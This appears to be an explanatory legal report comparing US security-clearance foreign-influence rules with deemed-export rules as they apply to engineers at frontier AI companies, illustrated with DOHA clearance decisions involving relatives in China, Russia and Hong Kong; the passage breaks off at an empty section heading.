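# Foreign-influence tests for access to frontier AI: security clearances and deemed-export rules compared

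## Clearances, export licences and access to frontier AI

In the United States, two separate bodies of law affect whether a person with foreign connections may work with an advanced AI system. One governs security clearances, which are government findings that particular people are eligible for access to classified information. The other governs exports, and it treats showing certain technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The two can treat the same person differently, such as an engineer who is a naturalised American citizen born in China and whose parents still live in Shanghai. Under export law, her employer may show her anything it may show any other American. If the same employer puts her forward for classified work, the official who reviews her file will probably consider her parents first.

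Both regimes are older than the companies that now build frontier AI systems (the most capable models of their time, including versions only the developer's own staff can use). Applying the regimes to those companies therefore partly involves deciding how existing definitions cover new circumstances.

### What each regime protects, and who decides

Clearances protect classified information. Under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4, information is classified when someone has determined, under Executive Order 13526 or the Atomic Energy Act, that it requires protection against unauthorised disclosure. Sensitivity alone is not enough. Executive Order 13526 also allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. The code that a company writes with its own money is therefore ordinarily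 a trade secret, not classified information. The same is true of its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who also has the model's architecture run it.

Whether a person needs a clearance depends on the work they will do. SEAD 4 applies to federal employees, contractors, subcontractors, licensees, grantees and consultants whose work requires access to classified information. It also covers anyone in a "sensitive position", a post within or in support of an agency whose occupant could do material harm to national security even without access to classified information. A government agency makes the decision, regardless of the employer's view of the candidate. Its adjudicators weigh 13 guidelines, lettered A to M, in light of the person's whole history. They may approve only where eligibility is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States",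 and must resolve any doubt against the applicant. The directive forbids discrimination on the basis of national origin, but under Guideline B, on foreign influence, contact with relatives abroad can be grounds for refusal if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation.

The most relevant export rules here are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civil and dual-use items and are administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rules define "technology" as the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as a design drawing or an engineer's know-how. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part 734 of the rules, treats any release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". This provision does not cover object code, the compiled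 form of a program that machines execute. A release can happen through a conversation or a look at a colleague's screen. The export is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so explaining a controlled design to a German citizen in California legally amounts to sending it to Germany.

Under the deemed-export rules, the company first decides for itself whether it needs a licence. It must apply to the government only if its technology is on the Commerce Control List, the person receiving it is a foreign person, sending the same technology to that person's country would require a licence, and no licence exception is available, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Deemed Export FAQs*. (BIS dates that guidance to before 2013, but its treatment of immigration status agrees with the current regulations.) Published information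 and the results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR, and low-sensitivity technology that is not on the list, known as EAR99, seldom needs a licence. The same guidance states that the EAR do not regulate hiring. A company may employ anyone with the right to work in the United States, but it may need a licence before giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology.

The two regimes therefore have different defaults. An engineer has no access to classified information until an agency has made a favourable finding about her, but her employer may share controlled technology with her without asking the government unless the technology, her status and the country together create a licence requirement.

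### The statuses that matter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines a "foreign person" as an individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual". Lawful permanent residents, usually called green-card holders, are non-citizens who may live in the country indefinitely. Protected individuals include refugees and people who have been granted asylum, but not people whose asylum claims are pending. The deemed-export rule covers everyone else, including tourists and senior researchers on work visas.

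Clearances, by contrast, are open only to US citizens, which excludes a significant portion of the AI experts working in America, as LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in its report *Building AI Surge Capacity*. As a narrow exception, Executive Order 12968 lets agencies give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a particular purpose, but this does not amount to a clearance.

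| Status | Deemed-export rule | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen by birth | Does not apply | Open to citizens; adjudicators examine foreign ties |
| Naturalised citizen | Does not apply | Open to citizens; adjudicators examine foreign ties |
| Permanent resident | Does not apply | Not available |
| Refugee or asylee | Does not apply | Not available |
| Visa holder | Applies; a licence may be necessary, depending on technology and country | Not available |

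The two sets of rules can treat the same person differently. A Chinese citizen with a green card may read controlled source code in California without a licence, but cannot obtain a clearance even if she has no living relative outside the United States. An engineer who is a naturalised US citizen with parents in Shanghai meets the citizenship or residency requirements of both, but only clearance investigators would then ask about the parents. They would ask much the same of a colleague born in Ohio who had married into a Shanghai family.

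For visa holders, the country matters as well as the status. In an example from the BIS guidance, releases to an Indian citizen who acquires British citizenship count as releases to the United Kingdom, even if he keeps his Indian passport. Where a person's status is uncertain, BIS will look at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country has the stronger claim. A clearance inquiry examines similar material, but BIS uses it to settle which country's licensing rules apply. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's parallel rules for military items, are stricter. An ITAR release counts as an export to every country in which the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

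Part 734 provides that a transfer of technology between two people in the United States is not an export if the recipient is not a foreign person. Citizens and green-card holders can therefore receive technology there without an export taking place, but their status does not exempt them from export rules when they share it. If the naturalised engineer takes a controlled file on a visit to Shanghai, she exports it, and if she explains it to a teammate on a student visa, she makes a deemed export.

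### Kinds of access to a model

People speak loosely of "access" to a frontier AI system, and the law attaches very different consequences to the acts that the word covers.

The most common way to use frontier AI is to prompt a public model, which doesn't show the user its source code or weights. A release under the EAR requires that the person learn controlled technology or see source code, so an ordinary chat session will rarely raise a deemed-export question. The government can still intervene, as it did with the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required the company to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

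Prompting an unreleased model is technically the same act as prompting a public one, but the people who do it are employees or invited testers, and the model may lack the public version's safeguards. The definitions of export and release in part 734 do not distinguish between released and unreleased models. It is harder to say how the rules apply if such a model answers with information that is itself controlled. Part 734 requires authorisation for an act that causes a release "to yourself or another person", which could arguably cover a foreign tester who extracts controlled technology through a prompt. But the provision presupposes that the information was already subject to the EAR, and its drafters evidently did not have in mind a machine that composes its answers.

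The deemed-export rule applies most obviously to reading source code. An engineer on a visa who opens a company's training-code repository receives source code in the regulatory sense. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the code's classification on the Commerce Control List and on her country of citizenship or residence.

Copying the weights is in practice the most consequential form of access short of running the company, because the copy can go on working elsewhere. In January 2025 Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a control on the weights of the most advanced models under a new list entry, 4E091. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It had not completed the rescission a year later. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and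 Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of Congress, describes the rule as still legally in effect, although its licensing requirements no longer function in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's published definitions, current on 11 August 2026, still refer readers to entry 4E091 for the meaning of "model weights".

Running a classified evaluation falls under security clearance rules. Even if the model is a commercial product that millions of people use, the test questions or the results are classified, so everyone who handles them needs a clearance. A permanent resident who wrote much of the model's training code could be ineligible to see the results.

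### Which AI staff need a clearance now

People need a clearance because they come into contact with government secrets or hold a sensitive post in support of an agency, not because of how capable or dangerous the model is. In an AI company, they are mainly the engineers who install and maintain models on classified government systems and the staff who take part in classified testing. Others, such as a security specialist who receives classified threat intelligence, may need a clearance for a specific contract.

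The public federal rules require no clearance for ordinary commercial model development. SEAD 4 covers private employees only if their work requires access to classified information or places them in a sensitive position, and training a model for sale does neither. The EAR restrict releases of technology based on the recipient's status at the time, and do not regulate employment. A researcher can therefore design, train and modify a frontier AI system, and hold its weights, without any government official examining her relatives, debts or travel. Her employer may still examine them under its own policies.

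The number of cleared staff is nevertheless likely to grow. According to the Congressional Research Service, NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security professionals. Some of that work will presumably take place on classified systems, and developers will need cleared staff to support it. LawAI reports that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, a further restricted category, can take from six months to more than a year. A developer that releases a new model every few months may therefore have replaced a model before the staff meant to support it are cleared.

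### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The most direct link so far between frontier AI and classified government work is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are "covered frontier models" under the order. This category is narrower than frontier AI in the general sense. The House Republican Policy Committee's short summary of the order, which has the same title, quotes intelligence-community guidance that defines a frontier model as any general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance. The order's threshold is based on cyber capability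 alone, and the order leaves the level to the classified process.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework. Developers could ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help to select those partners. The order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or "preclearance", which here means government approval of models, not the vetting of people. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation may still be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that refuse could face national security scrutiny and reputational damage.

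The published text of the order contains very little about staff access. It makes the government's access to covered models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, among others. Insider risk is the closest the order comes to personnel vetting, but in context it seems to concern the people who handle a model after the developer has shared it. The Mondaq commentary likewise treats these requirements as protections for developers, with the details for weights and trade secrets left to implementation. The order does not mention the citizenship, clearances or foreign relatives of a developer's own employees.

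It also provides that agencies will share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". If an assessment remains classified, the company will need at least one cleared employee to receive it under the ordinary rules. The framework may well address whether the NSA gives uncleared engineers a summary they can act on.

The framework is not public. CBS News reported on 10 September 2026 that the White House had finalised it in August without releasing it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the unknowns included which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether participating companies have agreed to limit work on covered models to citizens or cleared staff, or whether the framework lets them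 choose their own staff.

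## How clearance rules weigh foreign relatives, contacts and property

Any employee who needs a clearance will face the adjudicative guidelines in SEAD 4, whatever the unpublished framework requires of AI companies. The Director of National Intelligence signed that directive on 10 December 2016 and it took effect on 8 June 2017, according to the Department of Energy, which applies the same guidelines to its own clearances. It replaced guidelines that the president had approved in 2005 and a separate set for intelligence work from 2008. ClearanceJobs (2017), a news site for people who hold clearances, reported that eight years of review had produced only one major change, to the guideline on foreign preference. In 2026, judges at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), the Pentagon body that hears contested clearance cases, were still deciding foreign-influence cases under SEAD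 4.

### The text of Guideline B

Guideline B treats foreign contacts and interests as a concern if they divide a person's allegiance or leave her open to manipulation, inducement, pressure or coercion, which can happen even to someone whose loyalty nobody questions. It covers business, financial and property interests as well as relatives. Adjudicators should also consider the country involved, including whether it is known to target US citizens for classified or sensitive information and whether it carries a risk of terrorism.

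The Security Executive Agent lists nine conditions that may disqualify an applicant. None leads automatically to refusal, and most apply only if the adjudicator finds something beyond the foreign tie.

| Condition | Foreign tie or conduct | What else the adjudicator must find |
|---|---|---|
| 7(a) | Contact, by any method, with a relative, associate, friend or other person who is a foreign citizen or lives abroad | A heightened risk that foreigners will use the contact to exploit, induce, manipulate, pressure or coerce the applicant |
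| 7(b) | Ties to a foreign government, country, group or individual | A potential conflict between the duty to protect information or technology and a wish to help by providing it |
| 7(c) | Failure to report or fully disclose a foreign association | The applicant had a duty to report it |
| 7(d) | Counterintelligence information, classified or not | It indicates that the applicant's access may involve unacceptable risk |
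| 7(e) | Shared living quarters with a person of any citizenship | The relationship creates a heightened risk of foreign inducement, manipulation, pressure or coercion |
| 7(f) | Substantial business, financial or property interests abroad, or in a foreign-owned or foreign-operated business | They could create a heightened risk of foreign influence or exploitation, or a personal conflict of interest |
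| 7(g) | Association with a known or suspected agent, associate or employee of a foreign intelligence entity | The association was unauthorised |
| 7(h) | Signs that a foreign country's representatives or nationals are working on the applicant | Their actions increase the applicant's vulnerability to future exploitation or pressure |
| 7(i) | Conduct, especially while travelling or living abroad | It may make the applicant vulnerable to foreign exploitation, pressure or coercion |

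Condition 7(e) can apply even to a husband or wife who is an American citizen, because the adjudicator considers the risk in the household regardless of citizenship. Condition 7(b) covers an applicant who might volunteer technology to help a country she cares about, even if nobody pressures her. Condition 7(c) concerns candour, so even an innocuous friendship can become a problem if she hides it.

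The directive also gives six mitigating conditions. Condition 8(a) applies when the relationship, the country, and the foreign person's position or activities make it unlikely that the applicant will ever have to choose between foreign and American interests. A sister who teaches primary school in Canada would easily qualify. Condition 8(b) applies when there is no conflict of interest because the applicant's sense of obligation to the foreign side is minimal, or because her ties to the United States are so deep and longstanding that adjudicators can expect her to put American interests first. Condition 8(c) applies when contact is too casual and infrequent to create much risk.

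The other three are narrower. Condition 8(d) covers contacts on US government business or with an agency's approval, and 8(e) gives credit for promptly reporting contacts, requests or threats from abroad. Condition 8(f) covers business, financial and property interests whose value or routine nature makes a conflict unlikely and that nobody could use as effective leverage. An old savings account abroad may well qualify, but a flat that represents most of a family's wealth would be less likely to.

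### Heightened risk and the country concerned

SEAD 4 does not define "heightened risk". In practice, adjudicators take it to mean a risk greater than the ordinary one of having a relative living under a foreign government, so having a foreign parent is not enough by itself. The tie must be riskier than most, usually because of the country, the relative's work or the closeness of the relationship. For example, two engineers who call their mothers every week can get different clearance decisions because one mother lives in Toronto and the other in Shanghai.

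For some countries, the threshold is easy to reach and mitigation is hard to prove. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), an Appeal Board decision about a man whose wife has family in China, restates the rule that an applicant with relatives in a country hostile to the United States bears a "very heavy burden" of persuasion. This applies even if the relatives have no connection to their government. Drawing on a 2002 decision, the Board reasons that people have betrayed secrets for many reasons, including threats against someone they love. It bases this on human experience and gives no figures on how often relatives have been used as leverage.

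The Board treats a country as hostile if its policies consistently threaten US national security. SEAD 4 does not list such countries, whereas the export rules sort countries into published groups. Judges instead take "administrative notice" of official facts about the country, accepting them without formal proof. In the Chinese case, these facts included China's authoritarian government and its aggressive pursuit of protected American technology. The danger can also come from sources other than a state's intelligence service. In a 2026 case involving Iraq, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals cited a rule that the judge must consider the geopolitical situation and dangers there. The Appeal Board had sent back an earlier decision in which the judge had not done so.

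The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals also presumes that applicants have ties of affection or obligation to their spouse's immediate family. Applicants can rebut this presumption, but showing that they rarely speak to their in-laws or share no language with them is not enough, because their concern for their spouse gives them a concern for the spouse's parents.

An applicant also gains little by calling relatives less often. Condition 8(c) requires contact to be both casual and infrequent, and the Board presumes that contact with immediate family is not casual. In the 2026 decision, it gave little weight to the wife's reduced calls to her parents because she had cut them back to help her husband get a clearance and the relationship had not changed. This is a sensible way to prevent people from changing their habits just to get a clearance, but it means an applicant with close family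 in a hostile country can do very little about the main fact against her.

### Ties to the United States and the whole person

She can instead offer evidence of her life in America, which is why condition 8(b) matters so much to immigrants. This might include years of residence, a spouse and children in the country, a home, a career and friends who will vouch for her. Applying the condition means predicting what she would do if a foreign government forced her to choose, and possessions are only indirect evidence of that. A house in California gives her something to lose by betraying the United States, but she would still care about a threat against her father.

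In the same case before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, the hearing judge had credited the couple's citizenship, about $400,000 in American assets and a child born in the United States. The Board found that the judge had not explained why these outweighed the risk from the wife's family. Deep ties to the United States therefore do not automatically outweigh ties abroad, and a judge has to connect the evidence to the particular choice the applicant might face.

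Adjudicators then weigh all the reliable information, favourable and unfavourable, to reach an overall "common sense judgment". SEAD 4 calls this the whole-person concept and lists nine factors: the seriousness of the conduct, its circumstances, its frequency and recency, the person's age and maturity, whether they took part voluntarily, signs of rehabilitation, motivation, the potential for pressure or coercion, and the likelihood of recurrence.

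Most of these factors are better suited to judging misconduct, such as a drunk-driving arrest, than family ties, such as a mother in Shanghai. Rehabilitation, for example, does not apply to having foreign parents. The potential for pressure does bear directly on foreign relatives, but it repeats the concern that opened the inquiry. In the case of the man with Chinese in-laws, the Appeal Board wrote that his circumstances created the concern and that his conduct and character were not at issue. A clean record helps an applicant show that she would report an approach from a foreign agent, but the agent might still approach her through a relative.

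Even under the whole-person concept, the Security Executive Agent allows an unfavourable decision based on a single guideline. However, an adjudicator who finds a serious concern may recommend approval with an exception if particular measures can manage the risk. A less serious concern may lead to approval with a warning.

### Allegiance, dual citizenship and foreign passports

Guideline A covers allegiance. The directive states that no positive test of allegiance exists, so adjudicators look for negative signs. These include involvement in or support for espionage, sabotage, treason, terrorism or sedition, and association or sympathy with people who attempt them. Adjudicators may treat the concern as mitigated if the person did not know of a group's unlawful aims and then cut ties with it, or if enough time has passed. Neither a foreign birthplace nor a foreign family is among the conditions.

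Guideline C covers foreign preference. Under the 2005 guidelines, exercising the rights of another citizenship could itself be disqualifying. The standard example was keeping a current foreign passport, which caused problems for naturalised citizens. Under SEAD 4, holding a second citizenship, or using its rights and privileges, is no longer disqualifying without an objective showing that it conflicts with US national interests or that the person tried to conceal it. ClearanceJobs (2017) explained that clearance holders across the government could now keep foreign passports and, within limits, use them. That policy had previously applied only to people with access to compartmented intelligence.

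An American who also holds a French passport must report it when the rules require her to, and must enter and leave the United States on her American one. Failing to do either may count against her, as may taking a post in a foreign government or military, using foreign citizenship to protect financial interests in violation of US law, or declaring an intention to renounce American citizenship. She may mitigate these concerns by showing that her second citizenship came only from her parents or place of birth, that she exercised it before becoming an American, or that she is willing to give it up if it conflicts with US security interests.

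The guideline lists applying for a foreign citizenship as a potentially disqualifying condition, although under its opening paragraph such an application is not disqualifying on its own. The two provisions are consistent if an application prompts an inquiry but the government still needs evidence of a conflict or concealment before it can refuse a clearance.

For most naturalised citizens, having foreign relatives is now a bigger concern than holding a foreign passport. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00962*, decided on 26 June 2026, Harvey (2026) found that the applicant had mitigated the concerns about foreign preference but not those about foreign influence, and denied the clearance.

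### One applicant, from sponsorship to appeal

The engineer with parents in Shanghai cannot apply for a clearance herself, even if her company wins a contract to install its model on a classified network. The company must sponsor her on the basis that she needs access for the contract, and it needs a facility clearance before it can do so.

She then fills in a long questionnaire about her relatives and in-laws, close foreign contacts, property abroad, travel, finances, drug use and criminal record. Under Guideline E, on personal conduct, refusing to give investigators full and truthful answers normally leads to an unfavourable decision. She may be able to mitigate the concern raised by her parents' address, but leaving it off the form would create a new and probably worse problem.

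For contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) usually manages the investigation. Investigators may interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives, according to a former intelligence official in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the fastest 90 per cent of industry cases took 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, as ClearanceJobs (2026) reported from DCSA figures. An applicant with close family in China has a fair chance of being in the slowest tenth, which those figures exclude. GAO found that much of the data reported between 2020 and 2024 understated how long the process took, so older figures may be too low.

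If adjudicators can decide in the applicant's favour from the file, she gets her clearance without going before a judge. If not, she receives a statement of reasons, which lists the government's allegations under each guideline, such as that her parents are citizens and residents of China. She admits or denies each allegation in writing and may add an explanation.

She can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge or for a decision on the written record. The written route can take months. In one Guideline B case at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, the applicant answered in August 2025, and the government's lawyer did not submit the written case against him until February 2026. At a hearing, the applicant can testify and call witnesses, and the judge can ask about relationships that the form lists only as names and addresses. A hearing can be simple. In the office's Iraq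 case, the applicant appeared by video call in June 2026 and offered no exhibits, while the government offered six.

Many applicants also appear without a lawyer. One of them waited nearly three years for his clearance. He applied in July 2023, the government notified him of its concerns in July 2025, and the judge granted the clearance in June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*).

Until recently, DCSA also held hearings in some clearance cases. Executive Order 12968 requires that a person facing denial or revocation appear before an authority "other than the investigating entity", and the general counsel of the Department of War (the name the Pentagon now uses) concluded that DCSA was disqualified because it conducts the investigations. In a memorandum, he suspended the hearings and declared void any decision that DCSA had based on the record of one. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported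 that a Justice Department opinion of 11 May 2026 reached the same conclusion about DCSA and extended it to intelligence components that investigate their own staff. The cases now go to DOHA, which will check whether people who lost were denied due process. It will also review the decisions that people won, and may reopen a case if an error has probably harmed national security.

Either side can appeal from a DOHA judge to its three-member Appeal Board. The Board reviews whether the evidence supports the judge's findings and whether the conclusions were arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law, rather than hearing the case afresh. It can still overturn an applicant's win under this standard. The man with the Chinese in-laws won before a judge on 4 December 2025, but the government appealed and the Board reversed the decision on 18 February 2026.

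### Reporting duties and continuous vetting

After granting a clearance, agencies now use continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records alert them to changes between formal reviews. The engineer will also have to update her questionnaire. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal management, reported that a policy DCSA announced in 2026 requires every contractor enrolled in continuous vetting to submit a new questionnaire every five years, whatever the level of clearance.

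Database checks will not reveal that she has become close to a colleague in Beijing or inherited her parents' flat, so the government relies largely on her to report such changes. A companion directive, SEAD 3 (*Reporting Requirements*), sets out what clearance holders must report. They must report private foreign travel beforehand and generally need approval for it. They must also report any contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity, and continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy. Casual conversation at a conference does not count as such a relationship. People with Top Secret access must also report things such as foreign bank accounts, property and business involvement, and voting in a foreign election.

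The engineer can visit her parents, but she should expect to file an itinerary first. Reporting the trip properly counts somewhat in her favor in any later review, under condition 8(e). If she doesn't report it, that failure is a concern under condition 7(c), even if the trip was harmless.

She must keep the government informed about her travel, her family and her flat for as long as she holds the clearance, although the deemed-export rule gives her employer no reason to ask about them.

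### Non-citizens and limited access

Executive Order 12968 requires clearance holders to be US citizens with a history that affirmatively indicates loyalty, trustworthiness and sound judgement. As an exception, an agency may grant a limited access authorisation to a non-citizen with special expertise, but only for compelling reasons connected with the agency's mission.

The authorisation covers only a specific programme, project or contract, and the government must be able to investigate the person's previous ten years adequately. The executive order bars access to anything above the level the government has determined it may release to the person's country of citizenship, and the industrial security rules for contractors cap access at Secret. Those rules also bar access to several categories of information at any level, such as nuclear weapons data and intelligence information.

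The country-of-citizenship ceiling makes the exception far more useful to some people than to others. The United States shares a good deal of classified information with Britain, so a British machine-learning researcher could in principle help with a classified evaluation. An equally skilled Chinese researcher has almost no chance of doing so, because the United States releases almost nothing classified to China.

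Limited access authorisations are the part of clearance law that most resembles export law, because the person's country determines what she may see, but the two treat green cards differently. A Chinese citizen who becomes a permanent resident is no longer subject to the deemed-export rule, while her access under a limited access authorisation still depends on her Chinese citizenship until she naturalises. Naturalisation removes that limit and makes her eligible for a full clearance, which involves questions about her parents.

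### The burden of proof and the courts

In a contested case, the government must prove any facts the applicant disputes. This is rarely difficult with foreign relatives, because she has usually disclosed the facts on the questionnaire. She must then explain or mitigate the concern, and the government never has to disprove her mitigation, according to *DOHA Hearings*, a guide on the ClearedJobs.Net blog. She also has the final burden of persuading the judge that a clearance is clearly consistent with national security, so a judge who remains undecided must refuse it.

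A criminal court, by contrast, gives the accused the benefit of the doubt. The standards differ because a verdict assigns blame for a past act, while a clearance decision is a forecast about someone who may have done nothing wrong. An applicant can lose her job over a mistaken refusal, but the government regards the damage from a mistaken approval as potentially much larger and impossible to undo. The rule can still be harsh on applicants with relatives in authoritarian countries, because uncertainty about a relative there is often just a lack of information, and the applicant may have no safe way of getting more.

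The Supreme Court endorsed this approach in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan had lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that reviews federal employees' dismissals. The Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures but not review the substance of the clearance decision. It reasoned that such predictions belong to the executive branch, that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that officials should err on the side of denial. It added that a denial need not reflect on a person's character, and gave the example of someone with close relatives in a hostile country.

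*Egan* concerned an administrative board, but courts have applied its reasoning to themselves. A judge will not ordinarily decide whether DOHA properly weighed an engineer's American children or her mother's address. SEAD 4 also states that it creates no enforceable right against the government. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit confirmed that *Egan* limits judicial review but held that the limit is not jurisdictional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). A court may therefore have the power to hear such a case even where it cannot review the merits of the clearance decision.

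Whether courts can hear constitutional challenges to clearance decisions is contested. The D.C. Circuit refused to hear such claims in *Lee v. Garland* (2024), according to *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a *Stanford Law Review* symposium. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a government lawyer went further before the same court in May 2026, arguing that judges cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason, including race or religion.

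## Clearance decisions on engineers with family abroad

Because courts rarely review the merits of a clearance decision, the published decisions of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) are the best guide to how officials apply Guideline B. The decisions omit applicants' names but usually describe their families in detail. *DOHA Appeal Board Decisions*, an index of appeals, covers contractors of the Defense Department and of more than 30 other departments and agencies. This group would normally include engineers at an AI company who needed clearances for a government contract.

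### Parents in China

In *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, Harvey (2026) denied a clearance on 2 July 2026 to a man in much the same position as the engineer with parents in Shanghai. The applicant, a 44-year-old mechanical engineer, came from China as a student in 2006, earned a doctorate at an American university and became a US citizen in 2022. His wife and three daughters are also citizens. The couple own a house, and his supervisor called him one of the company's top employees.

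The engineer's parents are retired and live in China. His mother was a front-desk clerk at a local hospital, and his father was a clerk for a government agency until he retired in 2007 because of a disability. The engineer called or texted them once or twice a week, mostly about health, food and family, and had visited China four times since 2018. He owned nothing there but expected to inherit a flat worth $100,000 to $150,000, which he planned to sell.

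Harvey applied conditions 7(a) and 7(b), on risky contacts and conflicts of interest. He reasoned that Chinese officials could pressure the engineer through his parents, for example by stopping a pension if they received one. He rejected mitigation under 8(a) because of China's intelligence activity, opposition to American interests and human rights record. The engineer's American ties were strong, but not enough to satisfy 8(b). Under 8(c), Harvey gave him some credit for the harmless subjects of the calls, but weekly contact with parents was neither casual nor infrequent. Harvey worried that someone might threaten the engineer's parents, and he thought that the engineer's access to classified information could add to their risk, though nobody alleged that the engineer would help China.

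The government had also listed the engineer's parents-in-law, who used to be farmers in China. By the hearing they were US permanent residents living with his wife and daughters, and Harvey decided those allegations in his favour. The engineer presumably cared about them as much as before, but the Chinese authorities could no longer easily reach them. Moving relatives to the United States may therefore be the most effective mitigation, although it depends on their health, their wishes and US immigration law.

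The official facts about China that Harvey accepted included an assessment that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also included the fact that AI is among the technologies Beijing has prioritised. A government lawyer could use the same material more forcefully against an applicant who builds frontier models.

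### A mother in Russia

Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00963*, also denied a clearance to a 43-year-old engineer with family in Russia. He had moved to the United States in 2016 because he disliked Russian politics, and had become a citizen in 2022. He owned his home, was active in his church and had not returned to Russia. He, his wife and their four children were dual citizens, and he had renewed his Russian passport in 2024 in case his mother fell ill.

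The engineer's mother was retired and diabetic and had no ties to the government. He said she would have emigrated if she could. He spoke to her one to three times a month and had given her about $5,000 over the years, some of it for dental work. His father-in-law worked for a private company that built power plants for the Russian state, and could expect a state pension of about $200 a month. The engineer's wife called her parents every week. She also owned a share of a Russian flat, worth about $52,000, but her father kept the rent.

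Harvey ruled in the engineer's favor on the flat, his siblings and his extended family, but against him on his mother, the money he had given her and his in-laws. The engineer contacted his in-laws only once or twice a year, about as often as he contacted his siblings, so Harvey probably ruled differently on the in-laws because the engineer's wife called them every week.

The engineer appealed, and the Appeal Board affirmed the denial on 16 June 2026 (Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, *ISCR Case No. 25-00963*). He did not dispute the facts but argued that Harvey had overlooked his relatives' lack of political importance, his loyalty to the United States and his compliance with reporting rules. The Board replied that Harvey had considered all the evidence, and that disagreeing with how a judge weighed it was not enough to overturn a decision.

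### A flat in Hong Kong

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals reviewed a grant of clearance less forgivingly in *ISCR Case No. 24-00750* (2025). The applicant, a 30-year-old employee of a defence contractor, was born in Hong Kong, moved to the United States in 2012 and served for eight years in an American military reserve force. His mother was a nurse and his father an entrepreneur, and neither had any connection to the Hong Kong or Chinese government. He spoke to them several times a month. He owned a flat in Hong Kong worth about $350,000, a gift from his grandparents, and his grandmother still lived there.

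The hearing judge granted the clearance in February 2025, relying largely on the parents' status as British Nationals (Overseas), a form of British nationality that could allow them to move to the United Kingdom. The Board reversed his decision in May. It considered a move purely hypothetical and noted that China and Hong Kong refuse to recognise the passport that comes with this status as a travel document. It also criticised the judge for warning the government not to "count on [him] writing a whole lot about China".

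The judge also made a factual mistake by treating the flat as a future inheritance when the applicant already owned it. He therefore concluded that most of the applicant's financial interests were in the United States, but the flat was worth far more than the applicant's American savings of about $80,000 and annual salary of about $100,000 combined. The Board thought the gift showed even more about how close the family was than about the applicant's finances.

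### Grants despite ties to China

Some applicants with family in China win their cases. Leonard (2019), in *ISCR Case No. 17-01420*, decided for a woman born in China who had been a US citizen since 2000, finding that she had met her burden on her family ties there. The government was trying to revoke her eligibility, so she may have had a record of protecting secrets that a first-time applicant would lack. Borgstrom (2018), in *ISCR Case No. 17-03488*, cleared a man with relatives in Taiwan and China. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2018) found that another woman had mitigated the concern about her contacts in China.

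A more recent grant involved business ties instead of relatives in China. In June 2026, Hale cleared a Spanish-born professor of semiconductor technology who had waited nearly three years. His field is close to AI because frontier models run on advanced chips. He had become a citizen in 2014 and taught at a leading American university. He had co-founded two American companies with Chinese nationals who had been his doctoral students, and had advised Spanish companies and research institutes, some of which received Spanish government money. His parents lived in Spain and had no government connections, and he saw them about twice a year.

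Most of these ties had weakened by the time of the decision. One former student had left the company they founded together, and the other had cut the professor's stake in the second company from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. Less than two weeks after his March 2026 hearing, the professor resigned from two unpaid Spanish advisory boards. The government offered no evidence about Spain as a country, and Hale found that the professor had mitigated the concerns about foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. An applicant can largely end such ties by resigning from a board or selling shares, but the engineer with parents in China had no equivalent step to take.

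### Taiwan and Israel

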